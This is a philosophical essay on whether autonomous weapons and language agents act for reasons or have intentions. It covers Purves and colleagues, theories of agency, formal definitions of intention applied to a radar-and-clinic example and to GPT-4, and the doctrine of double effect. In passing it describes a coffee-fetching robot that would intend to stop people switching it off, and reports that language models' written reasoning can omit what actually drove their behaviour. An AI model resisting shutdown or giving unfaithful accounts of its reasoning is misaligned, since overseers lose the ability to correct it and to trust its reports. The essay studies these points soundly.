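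They support the third step with two accounts of taking something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon thinks it is basically a matter of having belief-like attitudes about what counts as a reason. Mark Schroeder thinks the consideration has to stand out, so that a person who thinks about the act finds himself thinking about the consideration too. A gunner who fires at a radar because it endangers his side's pilots satisfies both accounts. A weapon that fires because a signal matches its target profile seems to satisfy neither, since nothing in it corresponds to thinking about the danger to those pilots. Purves and colleagues disagree with Sparrow, who granted that an advanced weapon would have beliefs and desires, at least in inverted commas.

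Another objection in their paper is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so a machine that runs on rules will sometimes judge badly. A machine that always reached the right verdict would answer this objection. The objection about reasons would still stand, because the machine would reach its verdicts without considering what made them right.

The machine's lack of reasons always counts against using it, but other considerations can outweigh this, for instance if it makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The authors apply this to a landmine with sensors good enough to tell soldiers from civilians. Such a mine would choose whom to kill without having proper reasons for its choice. The objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, which does not choose at all. The authors still consider the discriminating mine a moral improvement because it would spare civilians.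 That is surely right, and it suggests that the objection carries rather little weight once innocent lives are at stake.

The objection that machines don't kill for reasons might carry even less weight. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that a state has a duty to deploy autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well as the average human-operated drone. On this view, they need not do better because they already spare the state's own troops physical danger, psychological harm and the moral risks of killing. Anyone who still objects has to say how much danger soldiers should accept so that the enemy is killed by a person who has reasons.

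Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty. A car that must choose whom to hit no more acts for reasons than a weapon does, yet few people want to ban such cars. Purves and colleagues reply that cars serve peaceful ends and rarely make lethal choices, whereas weapons make them constantly. Dombrovszki answers that combatants are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the civilians whom weapons kill by accident. But the objection also applies to killing legitimate targets. He argues more convincingly that, in a just war, a weapon's purpose may also be to protect civilians and bring peace sooner.

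### Does the sociopath do anything wrong?

The first step of the argument is the easiest to doubt. Suppose Roger wants to cripple his rival, Rafa. One evening he sees Rafa assaulting a stranger, and nobody else can intervene. Roger cares nothing for the stranger, but he takes his chance and slams a plank into Rafa's ankle, reasonably believing that this is necessary to stop the attack. Roger is a nasty man, but the stranger would still want him to strike, and Rafa can hardly complain about Roger's motive.

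*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) presses this point, arguing that Purves and his co-authors mistake what makes an agent good for what makes an act good. The racist's motives reveal a great deal about him but may have no bearing on whether he should have fired at an invader who was about to kill his comrades. The flowers example does not settle the matter, because much of a gift's value lies in the feeling it expresses, while the value of stopping an invader lies mostly in preventing what he would otherwise have done.

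The paper's answer concerns policy rather than individual soldiers. Armies know that a few sociopaths will get past the recruiters, but knowing this is different from deciding to fight a war with large numbers of them. A state that deliberately recruited racists to kill the people they hate would endorse their hatred, and that seems wrong even if each recruit obeyed the rules. This argument works well for racist recruits but less well for machines, because a state that buys machines endorses no hatred. At most, the state shows that it does not care whether anyone thinks about the deaths.

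People may also be uneasy about the sociopath simply because they doubt that he would keep to the rules. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American private in Iraq whom the army later diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. Green told his fellow soldiers, a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He then left his post with others, took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl, and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. Someone who hears of a sociopath with a rifle will probably imagine a man like Green, but the sociopath in the thought experiment never harms a civilian. If this doubt explains the unease, then people's worry about the weapon is its reliability, which engineers can test.

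Actual armies also contain people who kill from anger or revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) therefore argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapon. Suppose that ninety soldiers in a hundred fire to defend their country and ten fire out of hatred. Someone who prefers a hundred machines must think that ten hateful killings are worse than a hundred killings without a motive. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks an enemy soldier is owed at least a moment's thought might not.

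Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later made the complaint one that belongs to the person killed. They suggest that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. A commander who sends a machine breaks this mutual understanding and so disrespects her enemy. This version no longer depends on the killer's character, but the sociopath is still a problem for it, because he is human and does not grasp the value of life either. If sending him also breaks the understanding, armies have been breaking it for as long as they have enlisted such men. If it doesn't, then the understanding does not require the killer to grasp the value of life.

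Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, explains differently why somebody should have reasons. She argues that soldiers have no moral duty to kill in war. Killing is at most permissible or excusable, and someone has to decide whether to use that permission. She takes an example from Alex Leveringhaus, who took it from Michael Walzer, in which a soldier comes upon a naked enemy. The rules allow him to shoot, and a machine would do so without hesitation, but the soldier may find it wrong because the man now looks like a fellow human being rather than a threat.

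The roboticist Ronald Arkin wants an autonomous weapon to kill only where there is a moral obligation to do so, and he thinks that military necessity can create one. Misselhorn objects that his scheme recognises five degrees of necessity, while a duty does not come in degrees. This objection is too hasty, because a duty may start at some point along a scale. Danger comes in degrees, for example, yet a swimmer plainly has a duty to save a drowning child when the danger to herself is slight. Misselhorn's better point is that an attack on a single convoy will hardly decide a war. Soldiers must therefore often be free to hold their fire, and the naked man's life depends on whether anyone considers doing so.

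### Whether the commander's reasons are enough

Dombrovszki finds it plausible that a killing is justified if the officer who ordered it had the right intention, whatever went on in the mind of the soldier. He adds that a weapon's likeness to a sociopath is an advantage to armies, which want weapons without feelings because such weapons will follow orders precisely.

Schieman bases this reply on the view that war is an essentially collective act. In his view, soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, so their ends are never strictly their own, and the community directs the violence through commanders. He illustrates this with General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American firebombing of Japanese cities and said that he and his staff would have been tried as war criminals if the United States had lost. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest that the bombardiers should have been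 tried. Some philosophers go further, holding that leaders' authority gives soldiers' actions a purpose that the soldiers cannot remove, even when they privately fight for something better. If commanders can supply the purpose for a person who has her own views, they can presumably do so for a machine that has none.

But the commander's reasons cover only what she has thought about. Schieman notes that when a human unit loses contact with headquarters, the soldiers are supposed to work out from their commander's intent what she would want. He contrasts them with Captor, an American naval mine of the 1970s that released a torpedo when it picked up the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could recognise a certain sound and attack its source. The officers who laid it had to settle everything else beforehand, including where to lay it, which ships might pass, and whether their country had any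 cause to sink a submarine at all.

Submarines of one type are alike in nearly every respect that mattered to those officers, so their reasons applied to whichever one came by. Now suppose that a commander orders an attack on enemy soldiers in a valley, and one of them is bathing in a river. Her general intention covers him, but she never thought about him and the weapon is unable to, so nobody has considered whether to spare him. Because nobody exercises judgement on the spot, such weapons should be sent only where little judgement is still needed. Schieman similarly recommends authorising a weapon to do less than it appears able to do. He compares these machines to teenagers, who often seem more mature than they are, so the law allows them to do some things and forbids others.

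The reply also raises a question about the word "decides" in the first step of the argument. In *Robots and respect* Sparrow concedes a similar point about his own later objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. In its strongest form, that objection depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing. If people kill by means of the robot, what respect requires becomes largely a matter of convention. The objection about reasons depends on the same assumption. Nobody objects that a rifle has no reasons, because the person who fires it has some. Purves and his co-authors therefore need a weapon that really makes a decision but lacks every attitude that usually goes into one. Whether anything could fit that description depends on what an agent is.

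### Agents with and without minds

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave one of the least demanding accounts of moral agency. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it responds. Whether it meets these conditions depends on how much detail an observer considers, since a program that seems to adapt may look mechanical to someone reading its code. They call an agent a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil, which requires no mental states. In their example, a dog that finds missing people treats the search as a game, so it is not morally responsible for saving a life, but it is still the source of something good. If an artificial agent is a source of harm, people can modify it or switch it off without blaming it.

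On this account, a learning weapon that hit only legitimate targets would be a moral agent with a good record, whatever its reasons, if any. That makes the account useful to an engineer who has to monitor the weapon, but it does not address the objection that motives matter in killing.

Deborah Johnson, by contrast, argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally but are not moral agents, because they do not intend anything. Designers build their intentions into a system, and users add theirs when they use it. A landmine differs from a stone that happens to trip someone, because people made the landmine to maim, but it does not intend to maim. On her view, any reasons a weapon has would come from the people who design and use it.

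Johnson's view fits a simple weapon well, but Berkich doubts that having a designer rules out intentions in every machine. He describes a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into the edge of a plastic disk. If every program were like the disk, a machine could only carry out its maker's plan. But some machines gather information that no programmer gave them, some learn by trial and error, and some run programs that evolved by mutation and selection. They are like a toy car that cuts new notches in its own disk whenever it meets an obstacle. Baker, who had once argued that computers cannot act, came to think that an object is not inferior just because someone made it for a purpose.

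So being designed may not prevent a machine from having intentions. It does not follow that a learning weapon has them, since a river also finds its way round obstacles without intending to. On Baker's early view, computers have no intentions, and she pointed out that they therefore cannot have wicked ones. If that view was right, no machine could resemble the racist soldier, and only the comparison with the sociopath would remain.

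Misselhorn places artificial agents between Johnson's artefacts and human beings. The people who write a chess program usually play far worse than it does and could not say which move it will make, so she thinks it strained to call its moves theirs. She counts a machine as a moral agent in a limited, functional sense if it picks out the morally relevant features of a situation as such and applies the right norm because of them. She thinks such a machine would come closer to acting well than Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The machine feels no sense of duty, but it would do the right thing because it had processed the moral facts.

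She also thinks that this limited agency depends on people. If humanity died out, a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help would no longer be a moral agent, even if it kept running, because nobody would be left to interpret the marks on its screen. The last living person would still be a moral agent. The machine is also not responsible for what it does, because it lacks consciousness and free will. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* asks somewhat more of machines. A useful military robot has to tell combatants from non-combatants, as soldiers do. Since it will sometimes be wrong, its makers have good reason to build it to respond properly to blame.

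If a flawless weapon met Misselhorn's conditions, a finding that a strike would harm a civilian would count against the strike and could stop it. This is an important difference from the sociopath, for whom harm to a person never counts against an act. Philosophers who think acting for reasons requires a mind dispute whether such a finding should be called a reason.

In 2021 Christian List compared artificial systems with group agents such as companies. A company can have aims, form judgements and act on them, although there is nothing it feels like to be a company. According to List, it can also be morally responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and controls what it does. He thinks a machine could in principle meet the same conditions. His argument is a problem for anyone who blames companies but insists that blame requires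 feelings. However, a company may get its moral understanding from its members, who feel things and can see why a harm matters, and an autonomous weapon has no members.

Other philosophers do require consciousness for moral agency. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be able to deliberate and to understand moral rules, and that both require consciousness. In 2021 Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies", after the zombie of philosophy, an imagined being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that something that cannot feel pain does not know what it means to inflict it, and so cannot respond to the reasons against inflicting it. This is plausible, since most of what anyone understands about cruelty comes from having been hurt. But feeling pain is evidently not enough, because a sociopath feels it and is still unmoved by other people's pain.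 And a person born unable to feel physical pain can surely learn that torture is wrong, though she knows other kinds of suffering.

A conscious weapon would not solve the problem either. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that robots raise serious difficulties whether or not they are conscious. Without consciousness, they will probably lack capacities such as empathy, on which human moral decisions rely. If they are conscious, they may have moral standing of their own, which makes it doubtful whether people may create them to do their bidding. An army with a robot that could act for reasons would therefore lose its excuse for sending it in place of a human soldier.

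### If robots are not agents at all

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Talbot, Jenkins and Purves examine what follows if robots lack consciousness and are therefore not agents. Many moral rules forbid agents to do certain things even for a good result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. These rules do not apply to things that are not agents, such as avalanches. If a robot is not an agent either, we can judge its movements only by how good or bad the results are. So it might be better for a robot to do what would be wrong for a person, such as killing one innocent person to save five.

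This idea is disturbing when applied to war. Suppose the bombing in Sparrow's case had shortened the war and saved more lives than it took. If the aircraft was no more an agent than an avalanche, it did nothing wrong, and the outcome was good.

Unlike an avalanche, the weapon is programmed by people. The engineers who wrote its objectives and the officer who launched it are agents, and the rule against killing prisoners applies to them. If they build a weapon to kill prisoners whenever doing so would save more lives, they have a general intention to kill prisoners, and the machine carries it out. Talbot and his co-authors treat the morality of building such a robot as a separate question. The inference is most convincing where no one has arranged the harm in advance, as when a falling drone can swerve towards an empty field or a crowded one, and we would simply want the better result.

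### Language models that can say why

Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow weapons that could not play chess well, answer quiz questions, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass for human in conversation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do most of these things. They can also answer Anscombe's question "Why?" in words. If someone asks a language model why soldiers should spare a man who has surrendered, it will usually give the reasons a decent officer would.

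The case that machines have beliefs and desires is strongest for language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and the means to act. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that language agents have both, drawing on an experiment in which such agents lived as characters in a simulated town. One character began with the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who noted the date and passed on the news, and several turned up. The program stored what each character had seen, wanted and planned in ordinary sentences, which the language model used to choose the character's next action.

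Some philosophers think that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Others require an inner representation that guides action, and others agree with Dennett that a system has beliefs if attributing them reliably predicts its behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents do well on all of these theories. Language agents also come close to having intentions in Bratman's sense. One such agent, a character in a simulation, decided to hold a party, stopped considering whether to have one, and filled in the details as the day approached.

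Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that ChatGPT does not think. In their view, thinkers are by nature rational, which means that they respond correctly to their evidence, and ChatGPT does not. People are often irrational too, so the argument works only if ChatGPT's failures are different in kind. A related worry is that a language model can play any character. It can produce an argument for sparing prisoners and, given a different instruction, one for shooting them. An actor who plays Hamlet does not intend to kill the king, and perhaps the model intends nothing either. This comparison does not settle whether a system has intentions if its makers have trained it to keep to one character and it acts in that character for weeks.

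Some researchers look for beliefs inside the model. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2025) proposed that an internal state should count as something like a belief only if it is generally accurate, coheres with the model's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model does. Their earlier tests show why they set such strict conditions. They examined methods that seemed to read from a model's internal activity whether it took a sentence to be true, and found that these could fail even on simple negations of the original sentences, evidently because the methods had picked up something other than truth.

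In work from 2025, David Chalmers suggests a way to talk about these systems in the meantime. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has a mind. Quasi-desires work the same way. But Scanlon and Schroeder were describing real attitudes, and someone who accepts the argument from reasons will say that the sociopath has quasi-reasons too, since he could also recite why prisoners deserve protection.

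A soldier without moral motives has no tendency to change what he does in response to those considerations, and a machine might be better in this respect. Suppose that a language agent controlling a drone notices that a soldier has dropped his rifle, says that it will not fire because the man has surrendered, and holds its fire. If it fired whenever the man kept his rifle and everything else stayed the same, the surrender made the difference. For Davidson, the surrender must also have made the difference in the right way, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence that it did. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models often used a hint hidden in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. But if the surrender did stop the attack, for the reason the agent gave, it would be strange to call the agent a sociopath merely because it felt nothing.

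## Formal tests of what a learning system intends

An agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but observers can change the situation and see whether the agent behaves differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a mathematical definition of intention on this idea. It starts from the fact that people lose interest in an action if its purpose is assured without it. Alice, for example, intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

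An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money, while the loss of the car is a foreseen side effect.

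The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. The robot could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway, so by this definition it intends all of them. That includes stopping people from switching it off, even if nobody told it to.

### A radar beside a clinic

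The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A machine can either fire or hold its fire. Firing destroys a radar station and the clinic beside it, and holding fire destroys neither. Suppose first that the machine gets a reward of 10 for the radar and nothing for the clinic. Then suppose instead that it gets 5 for each building it destroys, counting the radar station as a building. Firing earns 10 either way. What holding fire earns depends on what would be destroyed in any case:

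| Certain to be destroyed anyway | Holding fire earns, at 10 for the radar alone | Holding fire earns, at 5 per building |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Radar | 10 | 5 |
| Clinic | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If the machine is rewarded only for destroying the radar, holding fire is as good as firing once the radar is certain to be destroyed, whatever happens to the clinic. The machine therefore intends to destroy only the radar. If it instead receives a reward of 5 for each building destroyed, holding fire is as good as firing only when both buildings are certain to be destroyed, so the machine intends to destroy the clinic too.

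The damage is the same in both versions. A commander who ordered the strike on the radar, knowing about the clinic, foresaw the clinic's destruction but did not aim at it, whereas the machine rewarded for every building destroyed did aim at it in this formal sense.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) worked through a murder with the same structure in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which Ward and colleagues built on. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's nothing, he intends to kill only Rufus. If each death is worth 50, he would plant the bomb even if Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, because he would still gain from Sibella's death. He would also plant it if Sibella were the one certain to die anyway. Under a test applied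 to one death at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither.

To avoid this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for a set of outcomes that, if all were certain, would remove the reason to act. They also require that dropping any outcome from the set would restore the reason, which excludes side effects. When only the radar earns a reward, making both buildings' destruction certain removes the reason to fire, but the clinic is superfluous because making the radar's destruction certain is enough.

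Even a very small reward can establish intent under this test. If the machine got 10 points for destroying the radar and 0.01 for destroying the clinic, it would count as intending to destroy both, because it loses no points by firing and gains a little from the clinic. The test seems too sensitive here. If each missile fired deducted 1 point, the clinic would have to be worth more than 1 point before the machine counted as intending to destroy it. That is more sensible, because intent would then depend on whether the clinic was worth a missile by itself.

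Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on what else the agent could have done. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both outcomes. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. Suppose the machine could have used a smaller missile that would have destroyed only the radar. At 5 per building, its only reason for choosing the larger missile was to destroy the clinic as well.

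### The formula

Ward and colleagues define intention for policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe, and it is what a learning system acquires in training. The heart of their definition is an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

- $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows, and $\hat{\pi}$ is another policy that it could have followed, taken from a reference set that the analyst chooses.
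- $U$ is a number for how much the agent values some part of the result. $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of all these numbers, and $\sum$ adds them up.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value of that sum, its average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The subscript gives the policy.
- $Y$ is the set of variables that the analyst holds fixed, such as whether the radar is destroyed.
- $W$ picks out the settings in which the analyst holds them fixed. A setting is a full description of the background circumstances that the agent does not control.
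- $Y_{\pi|W}$ means that, in those settings, the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$, although the agent now follows $\hat{\pi}$.

The left side is what the agent expects from behaving as it does. The right side is what it could expect from behaving otherwise if the outcomes in $Y$ happened anyway. For the machine that values only the radar, $\pi$ is firing and $\hat{\pi}$ is holding fire. The inequality is false with nothing fixed (10 ≤ 0) and true with the radar fixed as destroyed (10 ≤ 10).

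Two further conditions complete the definition. The outcome must belong to $Y$, and the setting that actually occurs must be one in which the analyst fixes that outcome. Neither $Y$ nor $W$ may contain anything unnecessary.

The settings exclude lucky results. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal gets lost, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy has what she wanted but did not intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent never intentionally causes a result that it believes it could not have influenced. They criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for counting such results as intended, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the intended outcome with the best one the agent thinks possible, even if it would come about only by chance.

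Suppose the machine allows for a small chance that a second drone is standing by to destroy the radar if the machine does not. The machine fires and hits the radar, and the second drone was there. By the improved definition, the machine did not intentionally destroy the radar, because it would have been destroyed anyway, though most people would say that the machine did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a cause. In their example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle while Billy waits to throw his own in case she doesn't. They count Suzy's throw as a cause by also considering what would have happened if neither had thrown.

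### Reading intentions from behaviour

The formula requires knowing what the agent believes and values, which an analyst can't simply look up inside a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. The analyst makes an outcome certain whatever the agent does, and if the agent then changes its policy, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the analyst changes, and acts only where acting is strictly better than not acting. Without the second assumption, a machine that valued only the radar's destruction might fire even when the radar was certain to be destroyed anyway, since it would lose nothing by firing.

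Engineers could run such a test on a weapon before deployment by simulating a situation where the radar has already been destroyed and the clinic still stands. The machine should hold its fire if its goal is to destroy only the radar, but it will attack the clinic if its goal is to destroy buildings.

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. They used other researchers' earlier experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One agent was trained on the standard levels, where the coin is always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end. By the behavioural test, it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places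 went for the coin wherever it was and did not run to the end when they could get it nearby, so Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents did intend to get it.

The test was rough. Checking every combination of outcomes that might matter is infeasible, so the standard agent's result shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running to the end. Also, a coin in front of the agent is easy to get but not strictly certain.

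Even so, the experiments cast doubt on the radar example's assumption that the machine seeks whatever its makers reward. The agent that ran past the coin had been rewarded for collecting coins. If every radar in a weapon's training had stood beside a building, the weapon might have learned to attack buildings, even though its makers rewarded only hits on radars. An inspector could not detect this by reading the reward function.

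Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They noted its answer to a prompt, then added words to the prompt that made some outcome certain. In one trial, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number at once and not treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 told him to chew a 325-milligram tablet unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

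In another trial, GPT-4 was told to get the user to say "banana" once. Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana of his own accord, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice and stopped hinting. When he mentioned an apple, it kept hinting, so GPT-4 had intended to make him say "banana" but not "apple". When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered him towards monkeys.

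The researchers doubted the result of another trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. It would then resemble a man who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. The man did not intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to teach the user after all.

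A tester can easily make this mistake with a weapon. Any message that fixes an outcome also gives the machine other information, and the machine may react to that instead. The GPT-4 trials also used only a handful of prompts, and the researchers had to judge whether an answer had changed in meaning or only in wording. The trials demonstrate how to apply the test but don't measure how often it gives the right answer.

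Investigators of incidents involving AI agents in 2026 inferred the agents' motives from records of their reasoning. These records may omit what caused the agents' behavior, as language models' reasoning sometimes does. Where it is safe to rerun the events in a simulation, investigators could check an inferred motive by starting with that aim already achieved and seeing whether the agent still acts the same way.

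Later work has examined how much a system must know before it can intend anything. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which, like Davidson's, requires a desire for the result and a belief that the act might bring it about. Duff's definition does not require planning. The paper finds it plausible that an agent wants an outcome it is directly rewarded for, and training makes the actions that lead to that outcome more likely.

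Belief is harder to establish. A "model-free" agent learns which actions have been rewarded but does not learn to predict their results, and Ward and colleagues concede that it may be a stretch to say such an agent believes anything about those results. They cite a mathematical result showing that an agent that behaves almost optimally through a wide range of changes must in effect have an approximate model of causes and effects. There would therefore be a better case for attributing beliefs to a weapon that coped well when its testers moved the radar, the clinic and the roads than to one that worked only in familiar terrain.

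*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) treats intention as a matter of degree. The thesis introduces two measures, agency and the intention quotient, for agents that act under uncertainty. After unintended harm, it applies them to the record of the agent's behaviour and compares that record with variations on what happened.

A scale of this kind can measure how far the agent's behaviour raised the chance of the harm. If a drone's most careful behaviour would have left a 10% chance of hitting the clinic, its most destructive behaviour a 90% chance, and its actual behaviour an 82% chance, it would score 0.9 out of 1, having raised the chance by 72 of a possible 80 percentage points. But a machine whose only goal was to destroy the radar would also get the highest possible score for the clinic if firing was certain to destroy both, so an investigator would still have to consider cases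 in which the clinic stood somewhere else.

### Double effect and whose intention it concerns

The distinction between intended and foreseen harm matters most in the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, applies it to officers planning to bomb a military site among civilians. The attack is permissible if it meets four conditions:

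1. The act is permissible in itself.
2. The planners intend the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

The careful attacks on munitions factories that Anscombe allowed may meet all four conditions. A terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, fails the second and third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against thinking a harm is permissible merely because nobody intended it. The harm must also be proportionate, and plausible versions of the doctrine require people to reduce it where they can. Michael Walzer argued that they must be ready to take extra risks themselves to do so.

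The commander in the radar example wants to destroy the radar, and destroying the clinic does nothing to help her. If the radar endangers many lives, the clinic is empty at night and she waits until then, the doctrine may permit her attack. But if the radar were in the clinic's basement and the missile could reach it only by bringing down the building, destroying the clinic would be her means. The formal definition gives the same result, because if the clinic were certain to collapse anyway, the radar would be destroyed too and she would not need to fire.

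It is less clear how double effect applies if the machine is rewarded for every building it destroys. Double effect is meant to guide people who are deciding what to do, so it most obviously concerns the commander's intention. But even if the machine is only her instrument, its formal aim matters because it affects what the machine will do elsewhere. If it finds another clinic with no radar nearby, it will attack that clinic for 5 points. A commander who knows about the reward cannot call the destruction of clinics in the area a side effect of attacking radars, since some will be destroyed without any radar being hit. She may not want this, but the machine's reward favors it, and those attacks bring no military gain to weigh against the harm.

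The engineers who chose the reward may have used destroyed buildings as a convenient measure of success, without wanting to destroy any clinic. If so, no person had the aim that the engineers wrote into the reward.

A machine that does not aim at clinics can still be dangerous to them. If it earned 10 points for destroying the radar and neither gained nor lost any for destroying the clinic, it would fire however many patients were inside. If its designers subtracted 4 points for destroying the clinic, it would still fire, for a total of 6. If they subtracted 12, firing would bring a loss of 2 and it would hold its fire. Destroying the clinic is not the machine's aim in any of these versions, and only the penalties make it weigh that harm against the value of the radar, as proportionality requires. To find out whether the machine gave the patients any weight, a tester would have to vary the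 number of patients as well as what was certain to be destroyed.

Deciding that an attack is permissible does not settle who is responsible for the harm. Gould argues that double effect determines only what someone may do, and that the planners remain responsible for the deaths they foresaw. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise define blameworthiness separately from intention. For each alternative the agent had, they subtract the probability of the harm under that alternative from its probability if the agent acts. They reduce the difference if the alternative would have burdened the agent more. The highest result across the alternatives is the agent's degree of blameworthiness.

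Suppose that firing has a 60% chance of destroying the clinic and holding fire has none. If holding fire has no drawback for the commander, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.6. If it would endanger her aircraft, the analyst multiplies this by (N − c)/N, where c measures the added danger and N is chosen to reflect how far such danger should excuse her. With c = 4 and N = 10, the result is 0.36.

The choice of N is a moral judgement that lies outside the calculation. But the calculation has the strength that it can use probabilities other than those the agent had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and kills a patient. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. A commander who never asked what her machine had learned to attack is in much the same position.

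### Does intention make a difference to what is permissible?

T. M. Scanlon doubts that intention bears on permissibility in the way double effect requires. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers from 2000, he imagines a commander who brings the Prime Minister a plan for a raid that would destroy a munitions plant and kill a certain number of civilians. The deaths would probably also weaken public support for the war. The commander asks whether the raid is permissible. It would be strange for the Prime Minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander intends to kill the civilians or merely foresees their deaths.

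Like the critics of the argument about racist soldiers, Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from what it shows about the person who does it. He follows Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gives the example of a doctor who enjoys giving a dying patient a lethal dose of painkiller. The doctor may still give it, because the patient should not have to wait in pain for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

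In Scanlon's view, killing civilians to weaken support for a war is wrong because that benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. People mistake this for a fact about the killer's intention because they confuse two uses of a moral principle. Someone can use it beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to judge how the agent decided. On this account, whether a machine may destroy the clinic depends on what destroying the radar would achieve and how many patients would die, not on the machine's reward function.

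*Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory* (Picek, 2014) applies the same separation to drones. In Picek's view, involving more people in an attack does not change whether the attack is permissible, but it does change who is to blame, because some of them know more or have more control than others.

Cavanaugh (2014) gives one of several replies from defenders of double effect in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*. He begins from the view that common morality forbids killing the innocent without exception. Anyone who holds this view must distinguish forbidden killings from deaths that a legitimate attack foreseeably causes, or conclude that almost every modern war is impermissible. But Scanlon could answer that the prohibition has exceptions.

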